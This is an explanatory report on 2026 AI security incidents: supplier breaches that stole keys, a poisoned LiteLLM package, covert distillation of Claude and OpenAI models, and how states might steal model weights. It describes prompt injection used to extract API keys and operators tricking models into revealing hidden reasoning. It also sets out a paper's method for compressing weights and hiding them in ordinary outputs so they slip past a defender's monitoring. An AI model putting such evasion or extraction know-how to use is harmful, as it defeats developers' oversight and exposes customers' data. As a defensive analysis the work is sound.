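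Thieves can get free AI without stealing a key. In the mildest cases in Google's report, people persuade a company's customer-support chatbot to do unrelated work, such as writing code. Someone could try this on the retailer's agent today. More ambitious thieves rent hardware on the victim's account. In April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, an attacker used an exposed GitHub token to start high-performance graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, at the victim's expense.

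### Attacks on AI suppliers

An AI system's supply chain is the set of vendors, software packages, data suppliers and hosting services it depends on. Many of these suppliers hold their customers' keys and data, so a thief who breaks into one supplier may not need to break into each customer separately.

The Russian-speaking attacker Anthropic calls GTG-50020 broke into hotel-booking and financial-technology companies before deliberately switching to AI targets. In one of those earlier thefts, the attacker took about 26 gigabytes of data and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, either from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums. The attacker later tricked an AI vendor's evaluation system into revealing its credentials.

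The AI vendor's evaluation system ran outside material in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running things safely. But the vendor had put production keys, the ones its live products used, inside the sandbox. Once the attacker had these keys, they used them instead of their own to continue the attack against both the vendor and unrelated targets. The attacker repeated the method, with only small changes, against about thirty other AI companies.

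GTG-50020 was after more than keys, and its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes to the model through other companies, and according to Anthropic, all of them failed. Outsiders can't check this, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in it being true. Going through other companies makes sense because developers let selected partners and evaluators use some models before release, and a partner may be easier to break into than the developer.

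ShinyHunters affiliates used the same approach on ordinary business software. One broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for the Microsoft accounts of over 40 companies. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In a separate attack, an affiliate exploited a flaw in another provider's website, gained higher permissions, and took data from thousands of organisations that used its software.

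A person working by hand couldn't easily manage numbers this large, but AI isn't the only reason for them. The Salesloft Drift thieves had already reached hundreds of companies in 2025 through one supplier's tokens. The providers had gathered their customers' data and access in one place, and the agents helped the thieves sort through it quickly.

### The October 2026 break-ins

Fireworks AI runs openly published models for other companies, so they don't have to buy and manage the hardware. It has more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. The intruders took account and billing information and some customers' secrets (keys, passwords or similar credentials). Fireworks hired investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks, who attributed the attack to a well-known criminal group that was after money.

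The second break-in began on 23 October, when attackers broke into a Fireworks supplier, a cloud company that hosted its development machines. They reached those machines the next day. According to KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), they took secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights, among other things, from some customers. Fireworks linked the attack to a group that resells stolen access to language models. The weights could be valuable to the customers who were training those models, but nothing suggests that the attackers broke in to get them.

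In *Fireworks AI Breach*, Marc David (2026) compares what happened to three well-known customers that traced losses to Fireworks, including Uber and Cursor. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. The attackers entered it with Fireworks' valid credentials and read data from drivers' licences without setting off Uber's alerts. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had given Fireworks a key to stored records of what its coding agents had done. Some of those records contained credentials that nobody had removed, and the attackers used them to plant a tampered version of an extension in the cache of the store where Cursor users get extensions.

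The third customer was Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. It used Fireworks to run some of its AI features, including one called Insights that sorted customers' AI chats into categories so they could see how they were using AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) sets out how slowly the facts emerged:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 November | Fireworks told Notion that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data |
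| 3–4 November | Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted its data there |
| 6 November | Fireworks warned that the attackers might have accessed customer data |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirmed which data was involved |
| 9 November | Notion contacted the affected customers |

The data included chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most transcripts weren't labeled with their author or company, though names in the text could still identify the author. Notion advised affected customers to replace any password or key they had pasted into a chat. According to *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026), Notion later reported that the breach had also exposed API keys for other companies' services.

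Fireworks had promised in its contract not to retain this data, and Notion learned only during the investigation that it had. But 杨 (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, for the Chinese news site DoNews, that Fireworks maintains its service for running models keeps no data by default and that the company has no evidence of leaked prompts or answers. Both accounts could be accurate if Fireworks stored the chats for the Insights sorting jobs and didn't count those jobs as part of that service. Either way, Notion's customers had their chats stolen from a company many of them had probably never heard of.

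Fireworks was one of at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed security incidents in October, which Read and McCarthy called "Black October". *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) counts another twenty related incidents that vendors had disclosed by 23 November. Wiz sells protection against such attacks and decides which incidents count as related, so the total is less certain than the individual disclosures, which came from the victims themselves. Some victims were seriously harmed. Zeabur, a hosting company, announced that it would shut down because of its breach.

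Read and McCarthy found no single flaw or supplier that connected the victims of the wave. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI traced their breaches to stolen credentials. The hosting company Railway suspected a weakness in the system that builds its software, and Warp, which makes a tool for programmers, blamed an outside vendor. In all the published accounts, the intruders searched for stored keys, especially those that gave access to AI. OpenCode and another coding service, CommandCode, said the attackers wanted AI access for distillation. A stolen key can be sold to a rival developer as easily as to someone looking for a cheap subscription, so keys from these breaches may have supplied both markets.

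The thieves reportedly stole cryptocurrency too. Social-media reports collected by Read and McCarthy include an alleged theft of about $371,000 by someone who found the necessary keys stored at Railway.

During the same month, attackers exploited another kind of trust between companies. Customers of Qubole, a data-processing service, had set up their cloud accounts to accept requests from Qubole's account. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how someone with stolen Qubole credentials used this arrangement between 14 and 26 October to enter several customers' clouds and copy data and secrets. As with Uber, the requests came from a trusted account, so there was no obvious reason to refuse them.

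### Software packages that steal credentials

Developers usually build applications partly from ready-made packages in public collections. Whoever controls a popular package can run code on the machines of everyone who installs it.

On 24 March 2026, a criminal group known as TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public collection of packages for the Python programming language. LiteLLM is a free package that lets an application switch between AI models from different companies. It had more than 95 million downloads a month at the time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026). The malicious versions contained hidden software that collected credentials, tried to spread through the victim's servers and left the attackers a way to return.

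LiteLLM was a good target because it usually sits between an application and several AI services (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*), so a machine that runs it is likely to hold keys for all of them. Installing the second altered version was enough to trigger the theft, even if the developer never used the package (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

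TeamPCP was found out partly because its software malfunctioned. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, alerted others after it severely disrupted his computer, and PyPI blocked the package within a few hours. LiteLLM was normally downloaded about 130,000 times an hour, but not every download meant a new victim. Many downloads are automatic repeats, and projects set to use an older version wouldn't have received the altered one.

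The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) judged that the attackers had likely reached LiteLLM through another compromised tool, Trivy, which developers use to scan their software for weaknesses. Such scanners often run inside the automated systems that build and publish packages. These systems also store publishing credentials, so attackers who compromise a scanner can steal credentials to use in another theft.

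Before Lightning AI's October breach, attackers had also tampered with its package for training AI models, as part of a wider campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud. It isn't clear whether that attack contributed to the October breach. At Cursor, the attackers stole credentials first and tampered with software afterwards.

Anthropic saw several attackers use prompt injection against services that had built the LiteLLM package into their products, and steal the live API keys from the containers where it ran. This kind of attack can work even if nobody has tampered with the package itself.

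### Old methods and extortion

Very little of this required new kinds of hacking. Most of the thieves logged in with a credential that someone had exposed, stored carelessly or given to a supplier. These thefts are hard to detect because a valid login doesn't look like an attack. But even a company that knows little about AI can reduce the risk with familiar measures, such as limiting what each key can do.

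Concentration among suppliers is harder for a customer to deal with. Even if the retailer guarded its own key perfectly, it could lose the key because its AI vendor had passed it to a testing service. It could also lose its customers' messages because the vendor used a host like Fireworks. Each extra supplier brings its own employees, software and suppliers. The second Fireworks breach reached customers through a cloud company they may never have dealt with.

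Stolen data can also bring in money for longer than stolen access, because a company can cancel a stolen key but not a copy of its customer database. That is why so many of these thieves turn to extortion. ShinyHunters affiliates who break into a software provider threaten to leak its business customers' data as well as its own, so the provider faces pressure from all of those customers. They also targeted an airline and reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

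Extortion gives ordinary criminals a reason to steal from AI companies and research organisations, even if they could never use the models and research they take. SiliconANGLE reports that thieves stole drug research and an in-house model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both unless it paid. Publication would have destroyed the secrecy that made the research and the model valuable, so the thieves could make money from them without understanding either or finding a buyer.

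Extortion demands are a poor measure of what criminals earn, because victims seldom disclose whether they paid. Some thieves also make smaller sums. Many companies pay bug bounties to people who report security flaws, and one ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had broken into and extorted.

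## How do rival developers copy a model through its normal interface?

Some of the API keys that criminals steal end up with rival AI developers, who use them for distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers. They send the model questions much as a paying customer would and never access its weights, so protecting the weights doesn't stop them.

### How distillation works

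Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model they are training the student. The student's developer first chooses tasks similar to those it should learn, such as fixing software bugs. Developers can write the tasks, take them from public collections, or reuse questions from their own customers. A program then sends each task to the teacher and saves the response. Developers usually measure the size of these campaigns in exchanges, each consisting of one request and its response.

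The trainer then filters the responses, because the student would otherwise copy the teacher's mistakes. A program can check code by running it and maths answers by comparing them with known solutions. For writing, the trainer can have a model, often the teacher itself, grade the responses.

Finally, the student trains on the remaining responses. Given a task and the start of the teacher's response, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual next token more likely. The penalty it reduces is usually the negative natural logarithm of that token's probability, which is about 2.3 at a probability of 10% and about 0.1 at 90%. After many such adjustments, the student responds to similar tasks much as the teacher would.

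A rival can also use the teacher just to score the student's attempts at tasks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used Claude this way, according to Just Security, a site on national security law.

Many models write out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace is worth more to a rival than the answer because it may contain hundreds of steps that also work on other problems, while the answer to a hard maths problem may be a single number that doesn't show how to find it. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that student models trained on detailed reasoning did better at maths, science and coding than those trained on answers and summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep the full trace from customers, though they may show a summary.

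Distillation is often legitimate, even of someone else's model if the owner gives permission. Anthropic calls it "illicit" only when it is covert, unauthorised and carried out on an industrial scale. Legitimate and illicit distillation use the same technique, so a model's developer can seldom tell them apart from a single request.

### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Lawfare, a law and security site, puts their combined total at 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic identified Moonshot by matching technical details in the requests to the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff, and it checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against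 MiniMax's published product plans.

Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them. Each daily average in the table is a developer's total divided by the number of days it covers.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
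| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek made more than three times as many requests a day. DeepSeek's two-week count may also cover its busiest period. The security news site CyberScoop reported an earlier Anthropic count for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks. The two periods may overlap, so adding the figures could count some exchanges twice.

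Some exchanges served purposes other than producing training examples. In one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba and Zhipu also used Claude for ordinary engineering work, to help build the systems in which they train their models.

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the developers generally reached it through proxy resellers. The resellers created thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and used stolen API keys. Alibaba used one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that connected through home internet addresses. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

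Spreading requests across many accounts makes each account less conspicuous. Over ten days, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, which an office worker could easily exceed. At its peak, Alibaba had nearly 3 million exchanges a day through about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which is much easier to notice. Just Security describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated ones.

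### Customers who were using Claude without knowing it

Moonshot's 300,000 requests came from customers who thought they were using its own model, Kimi. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded the requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same to selected customers who used its models through outside coding tools. Xiaomi gave its customers its own model's answers but later sent their conversations to Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model to attract developers whose conversations it could use.

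Real customers are useful to a distiller because they supply varied, difficult tasks of the kind people pay for, but their requests also contain secrets. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another revealed working credentials from several large Chinese companies. DeepSeek forwarded credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic saw these requests because they reached its own systems, which the customers had never chosen to use.

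Developers can also buy other people's conversations. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which got them from intermediaries that had logged their users' exchanges with Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that the service was meant to collect users' exchanges with those models.

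This affects ordinary companies too. If the online retailer ran its support agent through such a service to save money, its customers' messages could end up in a stranger's training data.

### The government advisory and OpenAI's report

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA, which specialises in electronic intelligence) made similar accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They allege that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Anthropic's September report covers all of these companies except StepFun, and also covers Xiaomi and SenseTime.

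The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They dispute DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation. They also say the companies used systems that switched to another route when a provider blocked one, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning.

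OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an effort to extract its models' reasoning, which is hidden from users. In this campaign and several of those against Claude, the operators manipulated the model into reproducing its hidden reasoning where they could read it.

*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. There were 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot but wasn't sure that all of the activity was connected. These numbers are far smaller than Anthropic's, but OpenAI counted only prompts that fitted a pattern of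 extraction.

### Weighing the accusations

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and both would benefit if customers stopped trusting cheap Chinese models or the US government restricted them. But Anthropic gives many details, including dates, account numbers, the models targeted and what each developer did with the results. Some of these details are embarrassing for Anthropic, which had 151 million exchanges with one company it was trying to exclude.

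OpenAI provided much less. Johnson points out that its post gives no technical evidence or reasoning for blaming Moonshot, and OpenAI told CyberScoop it was withholding further information "for security reasons". This may be justified, because publishing the evidence could teach the operators how to avoid detection, but it leaves outsiders with only OpenAI's word for who was responsible.

The agencies don't sell AI models, but they serve a government that is competing with China over AI. Their lists of models contain some oddities. They write that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Two of the 12, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after R1's release. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or got the dates wrong. The Moonshot list includes GPT-oss-20b, which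 OpenAI publishes for anyone to download, so Moonshot didn't need fake accounts to use it.

The agencies also write that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic says the recent campaigns targeted its Opus models and mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, apparently Zhipu's. The agencies may know of requests that Anthropic left out. These discrepancies cast little doubt on whether the campaigns happened, but they are a reason not to rely on every line of the lists.

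The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a hedged claim about awareness, not a claim that the government directed the campaigns. On this evidence, the campaigns look more like commercial copying than state espionage.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's Commerce Ministry called them groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai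 treats the accusations as part of a new round of American technology controls.

The ministry is right that distillation is common, but this doesn't answer the allegations about fake accounts and stolen cards. Its complaint about double standards is stronger. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American developers for allegedly training on copyrighted work illegally. If the claims are correct, those developers also took material without permission, but that doesn't affect whether the Chinese companies did what Anthropic describes.

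Journalists' reports provide some support. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes China's use of distillation as broadening. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* refers to a clampdown on tactics that Chinese developers "have long relied on". Large-scale covert distillation very probably took place. The case against individual companies is strongest where Anthropic gives details. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government have all accused Moonshot, but they may not have done so independently, since OpenAI shares information about such incidents with industry groups.

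### How much ability the student gains

Academic research confirms that distillation works. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which small models acquired strong reasoning from a larger model's traces. The small models also picked up some of the larger models' flaws, such as needlessly long reasoning. One study the paper cites, by Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), improved an existing model's performance on competition maths with only 1,000 worked examples. That model had already learned a great deal from ordinary training, so the result doesn't mean that 1,000 examples can replace the rest of a model's development.

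A student model can give answers similar to its teacher's without becoming a copy. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) found that distillation made it harder for a tester to tell the student from its teacher, but detectable differences remained. Unlike stealing the weights, which gives the thief the whole model, distillation produces an imitation that is best at the kinds of task it was trained on.

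Anthropic's own research suggests that the gains can spread to subjects the exchanges barely cover. Anthropic found that distillation significantly improved coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected, and that distilled models could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges hardly mentioned it. According to Anthropic, the safeguards that make Claude refuse such requests don't carry over to the distilled model. Anthropic has an interest in reporting that the gains spread, but the finding is plausible because general reasoning is useful for almost any task.

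None of this work measures how much the data copied from Claude improved Kimi or Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Finding out would require training the same model with and without that data, which only the developers can do. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, but scale is better evidence of how much the companies wanted the data than of how much it helped them.

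Moonshot acknowledged that Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall. That gap is consistent with K3 having been distilled from those models, but also with Moonshot having built a good model with fewer chips. A developer that relies on distillation also has to collect new outputs as the original models improve. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that abilities acquired this way might not last as detection gets better, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

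### What the defences have achieved

American developers have so far relied mainly on their own defences. By mid-October, the US government had not added any Chinese developer to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

The most basic defence is to close accounts, but distillers can replace them within hours, according to Just Security. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against the whole campaign. Alibaba's second pool of accounts shows how difficult this is. Anthropic's systems can also require users to prove their identity when there are signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and they ban accounts that fail. Anthropic gives no figures for how well these checks work. They probably work better against invented customers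 than against a stolen key, whose owner is a real company.

The agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits and for subscriptions that are used far more than their price would suggest. They also want AI developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. There is a good case for this. Zhipu took answers about cyber security from another American developer's model and used Claude to grade them, so each developer could see only its own part of the campaign.

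Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, which Anthropic says makes stolen transcripts less useful for training, though a student model can still learn something from the answers and summaries. Anthropic also uses classifiers (programs that sort requests) to detect and block extraction attempts, and it has restricted how new accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation. OpenAI fixed the flaw behind the July campaign. Such defences have to work almost every time. One developer made more than 12,000 trial requests for Claude's reasoning, and although the vast majority failed, it then ran a larger campaign using the approaches that had worked.

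Anthropic's clearest success was against Zhipu, which tried to distil Fable's cyber skills. According to Anthropic, Fable's cyber safeguards interfered so much that Zhipu gave up on Fable. But its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

By late November there were signs of a wider effect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5 partly to OpenAI's and Anthropic's tighter blocks. If this is right, it suggests that distillation had been helping. But new American limits on the use of overseas data centres came into force in the same month, so the two effects are hard to separate. In a forecast that concerns only chips, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to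 grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Developers might also be able to prove copying after the fact. A watermark is a faint statistical pattern in a model's text that someone with the right key can detect. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes earlier research in which models trained on watermarked text kept a trace of the pattern. A developer could look for that trace in a rival's finished model as evidence of copying.

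The agencies' most controversial suggestion is that developers should subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that a model trained on them learns less. Researchers are working on ways to do this without making answers worse for ordinary users, but *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes distillation defences as still at an early stage.

The Next Web objects that every false alarm would give an ordinary customer worse answers, with no way of knowing it. Many customers could be affected, because genuine accounts greatly outnumber fake ones. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, of which 5,000 are fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine accounts. The developer would then give altered answers to 4,500 fake accounts and 9,950 genuine ones.

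Distillers may also be better than ordinary customers at noticing when a vendor alters its answers. The agencies report that the Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures, whereas the retailer has no comparable system. The retailer would complain the same day if the vendor blocked its account by mistake, but if the vendor quietly altered the answers, the support agent would start giving customers slightly wrong information and the retailer would probably blame the model.

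## Could a state steal a model's weights, and has one tried?

A highly capable state could probably steal a frontier model's weights. States regularly break into technology companies, but no public account shows one taking a leading model's weights. Rival developers can use distillation instead, though a state has several reasons to want the weights themselves.

### What the weights give a state

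*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that distilled models, which are trained to imitate another model, typically perform significantly worse than the original. A thief who takes the weights gets the whole model, including abilities that someone distilling it might not have thought to query.

Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can query, and developers keep some models private. A spy agency may want those models most. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), US officials revealed in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break certain encryption standards. If an unreleased model helped produce such software, attackers could not distill that model through fake subscriptions.

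A thief can also remove a model's safeguards. Some, such as the filters that check requests, run on the developer's systems and aren't stolen with the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that others are in the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse some requests. More training can undo this. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites researchers who bypassed the safety features of Llama 2, a model Meta had published, by renting one graphics processor for about $200. Today's best models are much larger, so removing their safeguards would cost more, but still very little for a state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a thief has none of the developer's legal, commercial or reputational reasons for caution.

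China's intelligence service takes these models seriously. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). But Chen was describing a danger to China, so his remarks aren't evidence of a plan to steal the models.

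### Ways to reach the weights

Someone stealing weights over a network goes through much the same stages as someone stealing a customer database, but has to reach a machine that holds the weights in usable form. A developer with many users has many such machines, because every group of servers that runs the model needs a working copy. Encrypting the stored file offers limited protection, since a server ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

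The second route is through suppliers. A frontier developer relies on companies that run its data centres, make its chips and write much of the software on its servers. Criminals reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud company, and states attack suppliers too. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security software company, reports that a North Korean group tampered with Axios, a software package that developers download about 100 million times a week. The group probably exposed millions of users to its code without targeting them individually.

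A state can also recruit or threaten an employee, or get its own person hired. RAND's experts gave a standard state operation roughly even odds of placing a job candidate. North Korea often places workers this way, though mainly for their salaries.

A thief with physical access can copy the weights without sending them over the network, where the size of the file gives the defender time to notice. A pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes, and copying that much at one gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes. Data centres have guards, locks and cameras to prevent this.

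### How long the file takes to move

A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Transferring it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

How fast a thief can send out a model's weights without being noticed depends on how much data normally leaves the data center. Brown and colleagues assume a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text a day, or about 240,000 bits. The service's traffic would then average about 280 megabits per second. A thief sending 1 gigabit per second would more than quadruple that traffic, which any competent defender should notice. Sending 10 megabits per second would add less than 4%. A service that also produces images and video has far more traffic, so a thief could send data faster without standing out.

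### What compression changes

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. Developers already do this to make models cheaper to run, and existing methods reduce the file to a quarter of its size with little loss. That alone would cut the time needed to send the weights from 18.5 days to about 4.6.

Brown and colleagues realised that a thief can compress a model much further than a developer can. The developer's compressed model has to run quickly as it is, but the thief can accept a file that doesn't work until someone has rebuilt and retrained it. Their method divides the weights into small groups, finds a limited set of typical groups, and replaces each real group with a reference to the nearest typical one. It then repeats these steps one to four times on the remaining errors. After the theft, the thief reconstructs approximate weights and trains the model a little more to repair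 the damage from compression.

They tested this on two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The scores below are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives about 25. The transfer times are how long the trillion-weight model would take to transfer at each level of compression.

| Bits per weight | File size | Time at 10 megabits per second | Result in the tests |
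|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 2 terabytes | 18.5 days | 56.5 (small model), 70.5 (larger model) |
| 3.01 | 376 gigabytes | 3.5 days | Larger model fell to 65.5 |
| 2.26 | 283 gigabytes | 2.6 days | Larger model fell to 61.2 |
| 1.52 | 190 gigabytes | 1.8 days | Larger model fell to 48.5 |
| 1.15 | 144 gigabytes | 1.3 days | Small model fell to 54.9 |
| 0.58 | 73 gigabytes | 16 hours | Small model fell to 48.4 |

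The best result came from the small model, which lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. Compressing the weights 14-fold would cut the 18.5 days to about 32 hours. The repair training used about a billion tokens, roughly one seven-thousandth of the model's original training data, so anyone who could run the model could easily afford it.

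The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.52 bits. But it got only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as much, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and less repair. At about 3 bits, the new method did no better than an existing one, which scored 65.6.

The abstract mentions compression of up to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", and the paper suggests that 160 times might be possible for Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. At 160 times, the trillion-weight file would take under three hours to send. That estimate is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals. Nobody rebuilt that model and tested its answers, so the estimate is a reason for more research but a poor basis for planning. Compression of about five times is well supported, and 14 times is plausible for a state that can do plenty of repair training.

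### Getting the data past the defender

All of this assumes that the attacker has already broken into the server and can read the unencrypted weights. The paper therefore shows how to shorten the last stage of a theft and doesn't address how hard the earlier ones are. It does make that last stage difficult, by assuming that the defender inspects everything that leaves. The thief has to hide pieces of the file in the model's ordinary answers to fake accounts, which Brown and colleagues model with a simple formula:

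days needed = (model size × compression ratio) ÷ (bits sent to each account per day × number of accounts × share of those bits that can carry hidden data)

They assume a model of 1.8 trillion weights, up to 200,000 fake accounts, and answers in which up to a tenth of the bits can carry hidden data. The table uses the upper limits, so it shows the shortest times the theft could take under these assumptions.

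| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |

With text alone, the thief receives about 56 kilobits per second, the speed of an old dial-up modem. The paper's main claim, that compression cuts a theft from months to days, fits the second row.

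Speed matters because each extra day gives the defender another chance to discover the theft. If that chance is 0.1% a day, as Brown and colleagues assume, a theft lasting 118 days succeeds 89% of the time, so compression hardly matters. If it is 1% a day, the 118-day theft succeeds only 31% of the time and the 3.7-day theft 96%. Compression therefore helps a thief most when the defender is fairly watchful.

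Several of the assumptions favour the thief. The tested compression level closest to the one assumed, about 28 times, lowered the small model's score by 8 points. The formula also assumes the same daily risk however many accounts the thief uses, but Anthropic found and banned a pool of fewer than 5,000 accounts that was distilling Claude. Compressing the weights requires computation on the victim's own servers, which could attract attention.

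### Defences against moving the file

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of changing the weights to protect them. They first trained a model so that its weights had less in common with one another, which makes them harder to compress. The gain was only 3% to 10%, which would lengthen a 32-hour transfer to about 35 hours at most.

The researchers also studied a scheme that keeps altering the weights without changing the model's answers. One part of a language model multiplies two tables of numbers. A defender can transform one table and apply the reverse transformation to the other, which leaves the product the same. Pieces that a thief copies on different days then won't fit together. But a standard mathematical procedure can bring the pieces back into a common form, and the researchers got one layer of a model working again with only tens of training steps. Recovering a whole model was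 much harder, so the scheme might still delay a thief.

The researchers preferred a watermark, a hidden message in the weights that records which server a copy came from and when. It takes about a tenth of a second to compute for one layer, and the full message survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. That is only about a thousandth of the training used to repair the small compressed model, and the researchers didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. The owner also has to examine the stolen weights to read the message. A watermark could therefore expose a company that published a stolen model, but a spy agency could run one in secret for years.

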